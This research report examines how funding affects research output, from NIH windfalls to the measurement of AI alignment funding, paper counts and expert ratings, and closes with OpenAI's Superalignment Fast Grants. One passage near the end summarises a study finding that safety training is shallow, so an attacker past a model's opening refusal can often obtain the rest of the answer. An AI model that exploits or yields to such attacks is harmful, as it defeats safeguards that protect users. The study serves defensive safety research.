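Areas that received more funding might also have been more promising, so the study compared areas with similar scores and the same number of applications near the funding line. The remaining differences in funding come from how applications are ranked. Each committee ranks applications only against others it has reviewed, and each institute then merges the rankings of many committees. Two areas with equally good applications can therefore end up on different sides of the line because of the other applications under review.

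Azoulay and colleagues tested whether the windfalls were due to luck. An area's windfall in one year didn't predict its funding in the year before or after, as it probably would have if general enthusiasm for the area had caused it. Among 8,704 funded grants near the funding line, the higher-ranked ones did not lead to noticeably more publications or patents than the lower-ranked ones, so reviewers' preferences there had little to do with later success.

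They estimated that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for an area led to 2.7 additional patents by private companies. The count included any patent that drew on research similar to the area's, whether or not the NIH had funded that research, so the total would not have risen if companies had simply cut their own research when public money arrived.

The result has two main weaknesses. Patents vary widely in value, and only 2 per cent of the company patents in the data were associated with drugs that had reached late-stage trials. Patents also take a long time to follow from funding. Ten years after the NIH awarded its 1980 to 1985 grants, only about 20 per cent of those grants had produced research that a patent cited.

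### How far shocks and ordinary comparisons differ

Azoulay and colleagues also estimated the effect without using windfalls, so their study is unusually helpful for judging whether funding shocks give better estimates than other methods. The table gives the number of extra company patents per $10 million, with the elasticity of output in brackets.

| What they compared | Patents drawing on similar research | Patents citing NIH-funded research |
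|---|---|---|
| Different areas in the same year | 4.5 (0.74) | 2.6 (0.82) |
| The same areas over time, with further controls | 3.6 (0.59) | 2.4 (0.76) |
| Areas with larger and smaller windfalls | 2.7 (0.44) | 2.3 (0.72) |

If the windfall estimates are right, comparing areas in the same year overestimates the effect of funding on the broader count of patents by about 70 per cent. Following the same areas over time removes roughly half of that excess. For patents that directly cite NIH-funded research, the overestimate is only 14 per cent.

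The differences could still be due to chance, because the 95 per cent range around the windfall estimate of 2.7 runs from about zero to more than five, which includes both higher figures. Relying on windfalls removes a source of bias but leaves much less variation to learn from.

The windfall estimate could also be lower even if the others are unbiased, because windfalls reach scientists who have already applied and so pay for existing ideas. A funding increase that researchers can see coming may also draw new people into the area, and Azoulay and colleagues point out that only the ordinary comparisons capture this. The higher figure might therefore be more relevant to a funder planning a publicised programme.

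In American medicine, funding shocks gave clearly better estimates than a crude comparison between research areas, but not much better than a careful one. Jacob and Lefgren's near-miss and ordinary estimates were almost identical. Alignment researchers probably can't rely on a careful comparison to work as well, because Azoulay and colleagues had thousands of observations on areas that shared a funder, a grant system and review procedures.

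### Higher pay and the cost of changing topic

A bigger budget doesn't always buy proportionately more research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee argued that much of the extra money goes into higher pay, because salaries are most of the cost of research and the supply of trained scientists grows slowly. Using survey data, he found that scientists' pay rose with federal research spending, especially in defence-related specialisms such as physics and aeronautical engineering. This can reduce research at companies without government money, since they have to pay the higher salaries too. His evidence comes from changes in national spending rather than a chance event that funded some scientists and not others, so military demand for the same specialists may explain some of the rise in pay.

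When extra funding raises pay, output responds less to funding than to staff numbers. In the previous section's invented example, a funder doubled subfield A's resources, and A's log output rose by 0.247 more than the comparison group's, which gave an elasticity of 0.36. If all the money goes on salaries and pay rises by 25 per cent, A can afford only 60 per cent more researchers. The elasticity with respect to staff is then 0.247 divided by ln 1.6, or 0.53. A funder deciding how much to give needs the 0.36 figure, but someone asking whether more researchers would speed up the subfield needs 0.53, because 0.36 would underestimate the benefit.

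Moving scientists to a new topic is also expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when the NIH invited applications on topics it had chosen, and found that getting a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic took a substantial amount of money. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers called a change of that size qualitatively small. The published abstract doesn't include the figure.

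Myers's evidence comes from differences between scientists and between calls. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the article, scientists responded much more to calls close to their existing work. In the draft, Myers estimated the price of moving them with a model of how scientists decide whether to enter a competition, taking each other's decisions into account. The estimate is less direct evidence than a payline provides because it depends on that model being roughly right.

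Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and found that the scientists who pursued targeted money may have produced enough to more than cover the extra cost. But if most of the people who respond to a new programme already work on similar topics, it may pay for a good deal of research that would have happened without it.

Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then let it stagnate. Universities had hired scientists and built laboratories during the boom, so more scientists were soon competing for a budget that had stopped growing, and a smaller share of grant applications succeeded. The boom is a poor natural experiment for measuring how funding affects research output, because nearly all of American biomedicine received more money at once, which left no suitable comparison group. The aftermath does suggest that investigators should keep studying the effects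 of a funding increase after it ends, since some of the researchers it paid for may not be able to stay.

### Diminishing returns

An elasticity below one means that returns are diminishing, because output rises by a smaller percentage than resources. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, tested for diminishing returns among 12,720 researchers in Québec. They related the logarithm of each researcher's annual output to the logarithm of their annual grant money. The slope of that relationship is the elasticity, which for the number of articles was 0.25 in health research, 0.32 in natural sciences and engineering, and 0.19 in the social sciences.

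If the elasticity of output with respect to funding is 0.25, a second grant of the same size raises a researcher's output by 19 per cent. An equally able colleague with no grant might use that money to produce as much as the first researcher did with one grant. This is the usual argument for spreading grants more widely.

The Québec figures are fragile, however. When Mongeon and colleagues removed 60 statistical outliers from the 3,142 researchers in natural sciences and engineering, the elasticity rose from 0.32 to 0.92. Doubling funds would then raise output by 90 per cent instead of 25. The elasticity also rose to 0.40 in health and 0.64 in the social sciences. About a fifth of the researchers had no grants, and zero has no logarithm, so the results may also depend on how the analysis dealt with them.

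None of this evidence comes from a funding shock. Researchers who would publish a lot anyway also tend to win more money, which makes the elasticity look higher than it is. But some researchers have large grants because they do expensive experiments, which makes it look lower. Either bias could be larger, so we can't tell the size of the effect from the Québec study, though several other studies found an effect in the same direction. Mongeon and colleagues cite an estimate for 720 American bioscientists in which a 10 per cent larger laboratory budget was associated with 7.5 per cent more articles.

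Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, found that differences in Canadian science grants accounted for at most 28 per cent of the variation in researchers' impact. They cite Berg's finding that the output of NIH-funded scientists levelled off above about $700,000 a year in funding. Fortin and Currie found no plateau, but all their grants were far below that level. They saw hints of a minimum, somewhere between $16,000 and $25,000 a year, below which more money made no difference, but had too little data to confirm it.

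A field's returns to funding need not diminish as fast as one researcher's, because a professor can supervise only so many students, while a field can spend new money on new teams. The windfall elasticities of 0.44 and 0.72 for whole research areas are higher than the Québec estimates of 0.25 and 0.40 for individual health researchers, which fits this explanation. The comparison is only weak support, since one study counted patents and the other counted articles.

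### When money or people disappear

Losing money may do more lasting damage than the same amount of new money can repair. In the single-grant laboratories that Tham and colleagues studied, the 40 per cent rise in staff dropping out of US employment was an increase of 3 percentage points. About half of the people affected appear to have left for good, even though the money eventually arrived. Tham and colleagues mainly measured careers, so their results don't directly show how much research was lost.

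*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Tania Babina and colleagues, 2023) compares American university researchers whose narrow fields suffered large, temporary cuts in federal funding with researchers in fields that escaped such cuts. The affected researchers published less and founded fewer high-technology companies, but they produced more patents. They seem to have patented more partly because they turned to private sponsors, who have more interest in owning the results. Counting only patents would therefore have made the cuts look helpful. The main worry about the study's design is that agencies may have cut fields that were already falling out of favour.

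Other economists have studied the sudden loss of scientists. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang compared the collaborators of eminent life scientists who died early with the collaborators of similar scientists who lived. They found a lasting fall in the first group's output. A later study of such deaths found that researchers who had never worked with the dead scientist moved into the field, and that their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The deaths seem to have made room for these newcomers. A death removes a scientist's ideas, influence and grants together, so neither study can isolate the effect of money.

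Fabian Waldinger (2012) studied the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists from German universities, which began in 1933. Among the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts, he compared those whose departments had lost colleagues with those whose departments had not. He found no evidence that losing colleagues, even excellent ones, made them less productive. The violent upheaval of the period also changed much else about German science, and his comparison removes only the changes that affected all departments alike. In contrast, Iaria and others, cited by Rohner and colleagues, found that output fell among researchers whom the First World War had cut off from the best foreign research. Access to new knowledge may matter more than having good colleagues in the same building.

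The latest case involves both cuts and the threat of cuts. By January 2026, the US National Science Foundation had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants. Rohner and colleagues collected 28,081 economics papers from 2020 to mid-2026 and classed 15,022 of them as American. After the policy changed, papers from universities that relied heavily on federal money became 2.5 percentage points less likely to use flagged words when discussing gender, race or the environment, relative to papers from other American universities. But the heavily dependent universities showed no particular fall in the number of papers, so economists there seem to have changed what they wrote about more than how much they wrote.

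Rohner and colleagues use a rough measure of exposure, the federal share of a university's entire research budget. The largest federal funders are the health and defence departments, so an economist could count as heavily exposed because of the university's medical school. When Rohner and colleagues classified each author only by the author's own university, instead of by where most of the team worked, the estimated effect halved and they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

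### What carries over to AI alignment

Extra money usually raised output in these studies, though less than proportionately. The same is a reasonable first guess for an alignment subfield, but the size of the effect may differ. A windfall of two average NIH grants was about 8 per cent of an average research area's funding, whereas a single grant round can double a small subfield's funding. An elasticity estimated from small increases may be far too high for an increase that large if there is nobody left to hire. It may instead be too low, because a subfield with three researchers might need ten before they can review each other's work and share tools.

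The best designs will be hard to copy in alignment research. Azoulay and colleagues had 14,085 observations, each covering one research area in one year, and used 50 applications around every payline. A typical alignment grant round isn't much bigger than that window, so an investigator would have to include applicants far from the payline. Funders could help by scoring applications consistently and keeping the scores of rejected ones, but it would take several rounds to build a useful sample.

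A study of alignment grants would also need to track rejected applicants. Some could take a job at an AI company, or apply to another funder as rejected NIH applicants seem to have done. Comparing them with the winners would understate how much a grant helps someone who has no alternative.

The money needed to get researchers to change topic may be quite different in a young field. Myers's estimate is probably too high for new graduates moving into alignment, who give up much less than NIH applicants who had often spent decades building laboratories and reputations around one subject. It could be too low for established machine-learning researchers whom a funder wants to move into agent foundations, since that is a much bigger change than the ones he called small. Goolsbee's warning about pay is especially relevant to grants meant to hire experienced alignment researchers, because they are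 scarce.

Funding effects might be visible sooner in alignment than in medicine. Alignment researchers often post papers as soon as they finish them, so an investigator might see the first effects of a grant within a year or two instead of waiting a decade for patents. But a modest effect will be harder to detect because alignment is growing quickly for other reasons, whereas conditions around NIH funding were much steadier.

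None of these events changed how easily researchers could check results, so they can't show whether money achieves less when checking is hard. Azoulay and colleagues report a difference between diseases that looks relevant. About 15 years after funding, more than 60 per cent of grants from the infectious disease institute had led to research cited by a patent, compared with 20 per cent of grants from the mental health institute. They warn against concluding that money for infectious diseases was better spent, because the institutes fund different types of research and because medical innovation is easier in some diseases than others.

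## Can alignment money and alignment output be measured well enough?

An elasticity of output with respect to funding is only as accurate as the data on both. Economists who study American medicine can look up every NIH grant and patent in central records. Alignment has no comparable records. Its money comes from dozens of foundations, donors, governments and companies, and its researchers publish everywhere from large conferences to online forums.

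### What the grant records contain

The most useful public record is Trace, a database run by Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants. In August 2026 Trace covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. Manifund compiles it from about two dozen sources, including funders' websites, American tax filings and recipients' own announcements. Anyone can download the data.

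AI safety is broader than alignment because it also includes work such as preventing misuse. Trace tags grants by cause, but Manifund warns that AI did most of the tagging and may have made mistakes. An investigator would need to sort the grants more finely, for example to separate interpretability from scalable oversight. This is hard when a grant supports an organisation that works on both.

Some funders don't report their grants, so Manifund adds its own guesses and labels them as estimates. One of these funders is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which makes quick grants to fill urgent gaps. Trace lists a total of $47 million for the fund but itemises only 9 per cent of it, so readers can't tell from Trace which subfields received the rest.

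### Money that the records miss

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, last updated in November 2026, describes several large grants missing from the public database of Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder in the field. One is the $160 million grant to Resolution. The database listed $240.6 million of grants for 2026 from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, so the missing grant was equal to two-thirds of the listed total.

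Published totals also change. The 2025 figure for another Coefficient Giving fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in autumn 2026, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants. Researchers who download the data a few weeks apart could get different results, so careful researchers would save a dated copy.

AI companies' spending on their own alignment research is a larger gap, because none of Trace's sources covers it. Suppose that grants to a subfield double from $5 million to $10 million, while companies spend another $15 million on it in both years. Its total resources then rise by only 25 per cent. If its log output rises by 0.247 more than the comparison group's, as in the earlier subfield A example, the true elasticity is 0.247 divided by ln 1.25, or 1.11. An investigator who knew only about the grants would get 0.36.

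Computing power is hard to value. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Its real worth to a team depends on what the team would otherwise have bought. A group training large models might save a lot of money, whereas agent foundations researchers, who mostly do mathematics, might have little use for it.

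Timing causes further errors. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. A database that records the whole sum in 2025 will show a jump followed by a drop, even if BlueDot spends about $8.5 million each year. BlueDot also makes grants, so an investigator who adds up both organisations' grants may count some money twice.

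Funders often announce money long before they pay it. By September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had approved more than $750 million in grants across all its programmes but paid out less than $200 million. Some announced money never arrives. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, withdrew one grant recommendation three days after publishing it.

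These errors do more damage to a study of changes than to a comparison between subfields. Random errors in a measure of resources pull the estimated elasticity towards zero:

estimated b = true b × (variance of true resources) / (variance of true resources + variance of errors)

Measurement error can shrink an elasticity estimated from growth in resources much more than one estimated by comparing subfields. Suppose log resources have a variance of 1 across subfields, and the error in each year's figure has a variance of 0.05. If the true elasticity is 0.36, a comparison between subfields would give 0.34. But if most subfields grow at similar rates, true growth from one year to the next might have a variance of only 0.05. Growth is calculated from two years' figures, each with its own error, so its error variance is 0.10. The estimate would then fall to 0.12, a third of the true value.

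Large funding shocks mostly avoid this problem. If a grant doubles a team's budget, the change is much bigger than most bookkeeping errors, and the team's accounts will show when it spent the money and on what. Investigators could therefore measure the added spending quite well for a few large grants if the recipients cooperated. To do the same for the whole field, they would need accounts from the AI companies.

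### Counting papers

The most recent count of output comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026, written with Serena Oduro), which argues that AI safety research neglects harm to Black people. To test that claim, Silva counted safety papers. He used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences, and found 3,172 that seemed to be about safety. He then used a second model to remove those in which safety was a side issue, which left 2,182.

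| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 6,946 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 10,736 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 14,513 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 20,160 | 6.4% |

Silva repeated the classification on a sample with a model from a different developer. The two models agreed 85 per cent of the time on whether safety was central enough for a paper to count, but they would often have agreed by chance because most of the screened papers passed this test. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 for sorting papers into groups of subfields, which is more encouraging for a study of one subfield. The errors probably didn't create the growth in the table, because the looser first-stage count rose in much the same way.

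The definition of safety matters more. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers for keywords and had a language model check the matches. They found 2,874 papers purely about safety, which they defined to include making AI systems more robust and easier to explain. Silva put most such work in a separate category. Silva's data included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, but Silva's first model classed only 27 per cent of them as safety. A funder could therefore appear to have increased safety research under one definition but not the other.

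A count of alignment papers can also miss company research if it relies on a single database. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability with authors from five AI companies and six American universities. They began with OpenAlex, a large open database of research, but it contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website.

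Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for joint work. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper. This reduced their totals by about two-fifths, which suggests how much a study could overstate one funded team's output if it gave the team full credit for every collaboration.

### Growth that has nothing to do with the grant

The number of safety papers in Silva's count rose 38-fold in five years, doubling about once a year. Between 2023 and 2024 it rose by a factor of 3.6, an increase of 1.29 in its natural logarithm. Suppose a subfield's funding doubled that year and its paper count grew at the same rate as the total. A before-and-after comparison would give an elasticity of 1.86 (1.29 divided by 0.693, the logarithm of 2), even if the money had no effect. A true elasticity of 0.36 would have added only 0.25 to the logarithm of output,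 about a fifth of the background growth.

Part of the growth in safety papers came from conferences accepting more papers of every kind. But safety's share of accepted papers also rose by a factor of 2.7 between 2023 and 2024, so measuring output as a share would remove less than a quarter of the growth, measured on a log scale.

Using other subfields as a comparison group would not reliably control for this growth, because subfields grew at very different rates in Silva's data. Interpretability and related work grew from about 19 papers in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, while agent foundations went from 6 to about 8. Papers on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from about 6 to about 770, which Silva links to the arrival of chatbots, since they gave researchers new systems to attack and protect. The 2020 numbers are too small for precise growth rates, but no plausible error would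 make these trends parallel. A grant study would do better to compare teams within a subfield.

Much of the background growth probably comes from more people working on AI. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the long-run growth in computer science papers to an increase in the number of authors rather than in output per author. If alignment is similar, the number of papers mostly tracks the number of researchers. A grant that doubled the number of researchers would then roughly double the number of papers, even if no one understood alignment any better.

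### Research outside conferences

Conference papers usually appear months after submission, and rejected authors often try again at the next conference. A grant paid in the autumn might not affect the paper count until the following year or the year after. Preprints, which researchers post online before review, have earlier dates, but Roytburg and Miller left them out, partly because they were unreviewed and partly because many would turn up again as conference papers. Matching titles and authors would remove most of the duplicates but would not show which unreviewed papers were good.

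Silva's count also excludes workshops, journals and company reports. It includes only 37 papers on agent foundations over six years, but much of that subfield's work appears on forums. Adding forum posts would create a new problem, since they range from passing thoughts to the results of a year's work. Strauss and colleagues faced a similar problem with company websites. They counted research posts but left out product promotions and posts that repeated a paper. An investigator could apply a similar rule to forums, but would have to decide what counts as research.

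Funders can also affect where researchers publish. If a new funder prefers peer-reviewed papers, its recipients may submit work to conferences instead of posting it on a forum. The number of conference papers would then rise without any increase in research, much as it would if researchers relabelled existing projects as alignment.

### Citations, benchmarks and adoption

Papers that other researchers use get more citations, but so do papers with larger audiences. In data collected by Strauss and colleagues, company papers on generative AI received about 78 citations each and university papers about 22. The company research may have been better, but developers of famous models also get more attention. Papers in a fast-growing subfield attract citations partly because there are more people to cite them. In the 2025 forum post *TastyBench*, Parv Mahajan and two co-authors measured the value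 of AI research by how quickly papers gained citations, and said they suspected this measure was flawed.

Benchmark scores are quicker to collect. About 94 per cent of the safety papers in Silva's count used automated measurements of some kind. But a more capable model may score better on a safety test without any advance in safety research, so a funded team could seem to improve by switching to a newer model. Testing old and new methods on the same model would solve this problem, but research on agent foundations usually has no scores to compare.

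An investigator could instead check whether AI developers adopt a method. Adoption is good evidence that a method is useful, as it was for RLHF, but companies have more reason to adopt some kinds of research than others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) reviewed 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It identified three approaches that had few or no company papers and that companies seemed unlikely to gain much more incentive to pursue. One was multi-agent safety, which studies the risks when AI systems interact. A grant for that work could produce valuable results that no company used. Companies may also use a method without saying so.

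None of these measures works well for research that is hard to check, so the remaining option is expert opinion. In *Expert Survey*, 53 experts rated 105 areas of AI safety and security research for importance and tractability. These ratings reflect how promising an area is, not how much its researchers have achieved. If a tractability rating rose after a large grant, the experts might have been reacting to the grant.

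### How well experts agree

The best evidence on expert ratings comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research as experienced researchers do. Baig, Joren and Benton first had to find out whether the researchers agreed with one another.

A language model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal.

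Before any discussion, the researchers agreed 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49 per cent across all the revised scores. It reached 68 per cent only for revised scores in which the researcher reported strong confidence, less than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimated agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77 per cent. A more conventional method gave 83 per cent but covered only 50 of the pairs.

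On the same 92 pairs, the best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time, and the other models did little or no better than chance. None of these models could have replaced expert raters.

An investigator studying a grant should expect a figure closer to 53 per cent than 77. Baig and colleagues reached the higher figure by discarding close calls, which was sensible because they wanted a test with clear answers. But most grants probably improve research only modestly, so raters in a funding study would mainly have to judge close calls.

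Experts might agree more under other conditions. A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including discussion. Finished papers may also be easier to judge than proposals because they contain results. But the proposals were for empirical research, and experts might agree even less about theory.

### How a real effect can disappear

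Low agreement makes the effect of a grant look smaller than it is. Suppose that one paper in each pair really is better and that each rater independently picks it with probability p. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement, A, is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

which can be rearranged as (2p − 1)² = 2A − 1. Agreement of 77 per cent means that each rater is right about 87 per cent of the time. Agreement of 53 per cent means that each is right about 62 per cent of the time.

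Suppose a grant improves a subfield's research enough that a paper written after the grant is better than one written before it in 60 per cent of pairs, rather than the 50 per cent expected with no improvement. Raters who are right 87 per cent of the time will prefer the later paper in about 57 per cent of pairs. Raters who are right 62 per cent of the time will prefer it in about 52 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from no effect.

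An investigator with perfect raters would need about 200 independent comparisons for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this improvement. Imperfect raters raise the number to about 200/(2A − 1), where A is the rate of agreement, or roughly 360 comparisons when agreement is 77 per cent and 3,300 when it is 53 per cent. Silva found 37 agent foundations papers in six years, so even a study that added the best forum posts would have far too few comparisons.

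This makes the dispute about alignment circular. If people can't tell good research from bad, they also can't tell whether a grant produced more good research. Suppose money improves interpretability and agent foundations equally, but raters can judge only interpretability well. Money will then seem to have helped only interpretability. An investigator would probably conclude that money achieves less where research is hard to check, even though the fields differed only in how well raters could judge the improvement.

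A count of papers could make the same grant to agent foundations look successful even if the new papers were worthless.

### Would blinded ratings fix this?

Raters who know which papers a grant paid for may favour them or judge them more harshly. An investigator can reduce this bias by removing authors' names, dates and acknowledgements of funding, though this does not make raters better at recognising good research. Raters may still guess a paper's date from the AI models it mentions, so comparing funded and unfunded papers from the same year would be safer.

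More raters would help if their mistakes were independent. If each rater is right 62 per cent of the time, the majority of a panel of nine would be right about 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of a panel of 25 about 90 per cent. Twenty-five is a lot of experts for one comparison, given that Baig and colleagues recruited ten for their whole study.

A larger panel cannot correct the shared mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Experts who hold the same false belief about how future AI systems will behave would tend to agree, so the formula above would overstate their accuracy.

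Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted their reasons for disagreeing. In 37 per cent of cases, the cause was something that more time or clearer writing might fix, such as misreading a proposal or not knowing about earlier work. In another 44 per cent, the researchers either had different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise, or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. Longer reviews would probably reduce misreadings, but neither extra time nor blinding would show whose expectations were right.

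A better study would measure the raters' accuracy and correct for it. The investigator could mix in pairs of older papers for which later evidence has shown which paper was right, and count how often the raters chose it. If they did so 62 per cent of the time, dividing the apparent effect by 0.24 (2 × 0.62 − 1) would recover the true effect on average, but would also make the margin of error about four times as wide. Interpretability could supply such pairs, since later experiments sometimes overturn earlier claims. Raters in agent foundations would be the hardest to test, because later evidence has settled few of the field's results.

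## What did the Superalignment Fast Grants and the interpretability grant rounds change?

In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million for research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Two years earlier Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had opened a call that led to $15.7 million in grants, some of them for interpretability. In both cases new research ideas reached the same people at about the same time as the money, which makes the programmes hard to use as funding shocks even though each has a known size and a rough starting date.

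### What OpenAI offered

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2023 essay that too few people worked on alignment. By the end of that year he was at OpenAI and had helped set up the Superalignment Fast Grants. He announced them on 14 December in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a post on his site For Our Posterity, and thanked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, for supporting them.

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants offered between $100,000 and $2 million to university laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI was most interested in interpretability, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization (training a strong AI model under a weaker supervisor), but it also welcomed other topics, such as honesty and resistance to attack. Applicants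 needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it especially wanted to bring in newcomers.

According to the University of Virginia, OpenAI funded 50 of 2,700 proposals, or under 2%. If the whole $10 million went to those 50, the average award was $200,000, and at most two awards could have been for the full $2 million.

The grants probably increased some recipients' resources much more than others'. A student whose university already paid a stipend might gain only the $75,000 for research, though few students control that much money. A large laboratory might use $200,000 to employ one more researcher for a year or two. An investigator would need each recipient's earlier budget to calculate an elasticity.

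### Papers that credit the grants

Neither OpenAI nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published an evaluation of its programme, and OpenAI does not appear to have released a list of recipients. Most of the evidence on what the Fast Grants paid for therefore comes from funding acknowledgements in papers.

An early example is *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). It argues that safety training often changes little more than the first few words of a model's answers, so an attacker who gets past the opening refusal can often get the rest of the answer. Two of its authors, Xiangyu Qi and Ashwinee Panda, had a Fast Grant. Qi also had a Princeton fellowship, two co-authors had grants from elsewhere, and the team used computing clusters run by Princeton and the Center for AI Safety. The paper came out in June 2024, about three months after the date by which OpenAI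 had promised to decide on grants. The work had probably started before that date, so the grant may have helped the team finish a project they would have done anyway.

Some of the money supported work well outside OpenAI's priorities. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists unsolved technical problems that matter to regulators, such as how to verify what data a developer used to train a model, and excludes research that directly makes AI systems safer. One of its 33 authors credits an OpenAI Superalignment grant. Counting output only in the priority areas would miss this paper, although dividing credit equally among the authors, as Strauss and colleagues did, would credit the grant recipient with only 0.03 of a paper.

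Another author, David Bau, credits Open Philanthropy, which had funded him in its earlier interpretability round. If evaluators assessed the two funders separately, they could attribute the whole paper to each.

Acknowledgements are good evidence that a recipient worked on a paper while holding a grant, but they do not show whether the paper would have existed without it. OpenAI may hold better records of what recipients did. It asked them for a short progress email every quarter and required them to make their results public when the grant ended. The emails would give dates for each project and might also mention failed projects, which rarely lead to papers.

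### The idea that came with the money

OpenAI's Superalignment team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) when it opened the call. The paper starts from the problem behind scalable oversight, that people may be unable to judge the work of a much more capable model. Nobody could test that situation directly then, so the team studied an analogy in which a small model supervised a larger one.

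The experiment has several steps. Researchers first train the small model on questions with correct answers. The small model then answers a new set of questions, making some mistakes, and the researchers train the larger model on those answers as though they were correct. Finally, they compare it with an identical large model that learned from correct answers. The result is the share of the gap that the larger model closes:

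performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of questions right and a large model trained on correct answers gets 80 per cent. A large model that learned from the small one and scored 75 per cent would have recovered 15 of the 20 points between them, or 0.75 of the gap. If it just copied its supervisor's mistakes, it would recover nothing. In OpenAI's best-known result, GPT-4 learned from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, a much older model, and performed almost as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

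The paper's explanation is that the strong model has already learned a great deal about the task, so the supervisor only has to draw that knowledge out. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) proposed a more specific mechanism. Some questions contain both an easy clue, which either model can use, and a hard clue, which only the strong model can use. The weak model uses the easy clue to answer most of these questions correctly. The strong model learns from those answers what the hard clue means, and can then answer questions that contain only the hard clue.

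Weak-to-strong generalization was easy for other researchers to take up. OpenAI released its code, the experiments could use almost any two models of different sizes, and a group with modest computing power could start within weeks. Researchers could score the results against known answers, which made the experiments unusually easy to check by the standards of alignment research. It is harder to check how far the results apply to supervising superhuman models.

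Aschenbrenner, Jan Leike, Collin Burns and Pavel Izmailov also all worked on the paper, and OpenAI lists them as contributors to the grant announcement. They presumably made weak-to-strong generalization one of the grant priorities because they thought it would soon be productive. Research on the topic would probably have grown without the grants, as with the invented subfield A, whose funder had noticed a promising new technique.

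### Follow-ups that appeared before the money

OpenAI closed applications for the Fast Grants on 18 February 2024 and had promised a reply within four weeks, so if it kept to its schedule, it made its last decisions by 17 March. Any paper finished before then can't be the result of spending a Fast Grant.

At the start of February 2024, Sang, Wang and colleagues posted *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, which they called a follow-up to OpenAI's paper. They combined several weak supervisors to get better answers to science questions. Later that month, Yuejiang Liu and Alexandre Alahi posted a paper on training a strong model with several specialised supervisors. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) cites Liu and Alahi's paper among the earlier work.

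*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, March 2024) studied a variation in which people can supervise a model reliably on easy problems but not on hard ones. The researchers trained an evaluator on the three easier levels of competition mathematics problems, then used it to score another model's attempts at problems from all five levels. Training with those scores raised the second model's accuracy on a 500-question test from 28.8 to 34.0 per cent, compared with a previous best of 33.0 per cent from a model trained on all five levels. But accuracy on the harder problems rose only from 14.9 to 16.0 per cent, or about three more correct answers.

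Sun and colleagues cite a January paper by Peter Hase and others, on training models with easy data, as concurrent work. Hase's paper, like theirs, discusses OpenAI's results.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 December 2023 | Call opens, alongside the weak-to-strong paper |
| January 2024 | Paper by Hase and others |
| Early February 2024 | Paper by Sang and colleagues |
| 18 February 2024 | Applications close |
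| Late February 2024 | Paper by Liu and Alahi |
| 17 March 2024 | Latest date for decisions under the published schedule |
| March 2024 | Paper by Sun and colleagues |
| June 2024 | Qi and Panda's paper, which credits a Fast Grant |

At least four groups therefore worked on the idea, or something close to it, before a Fast Grant could have paid for the research, so the idea alone was enough to start some of it.

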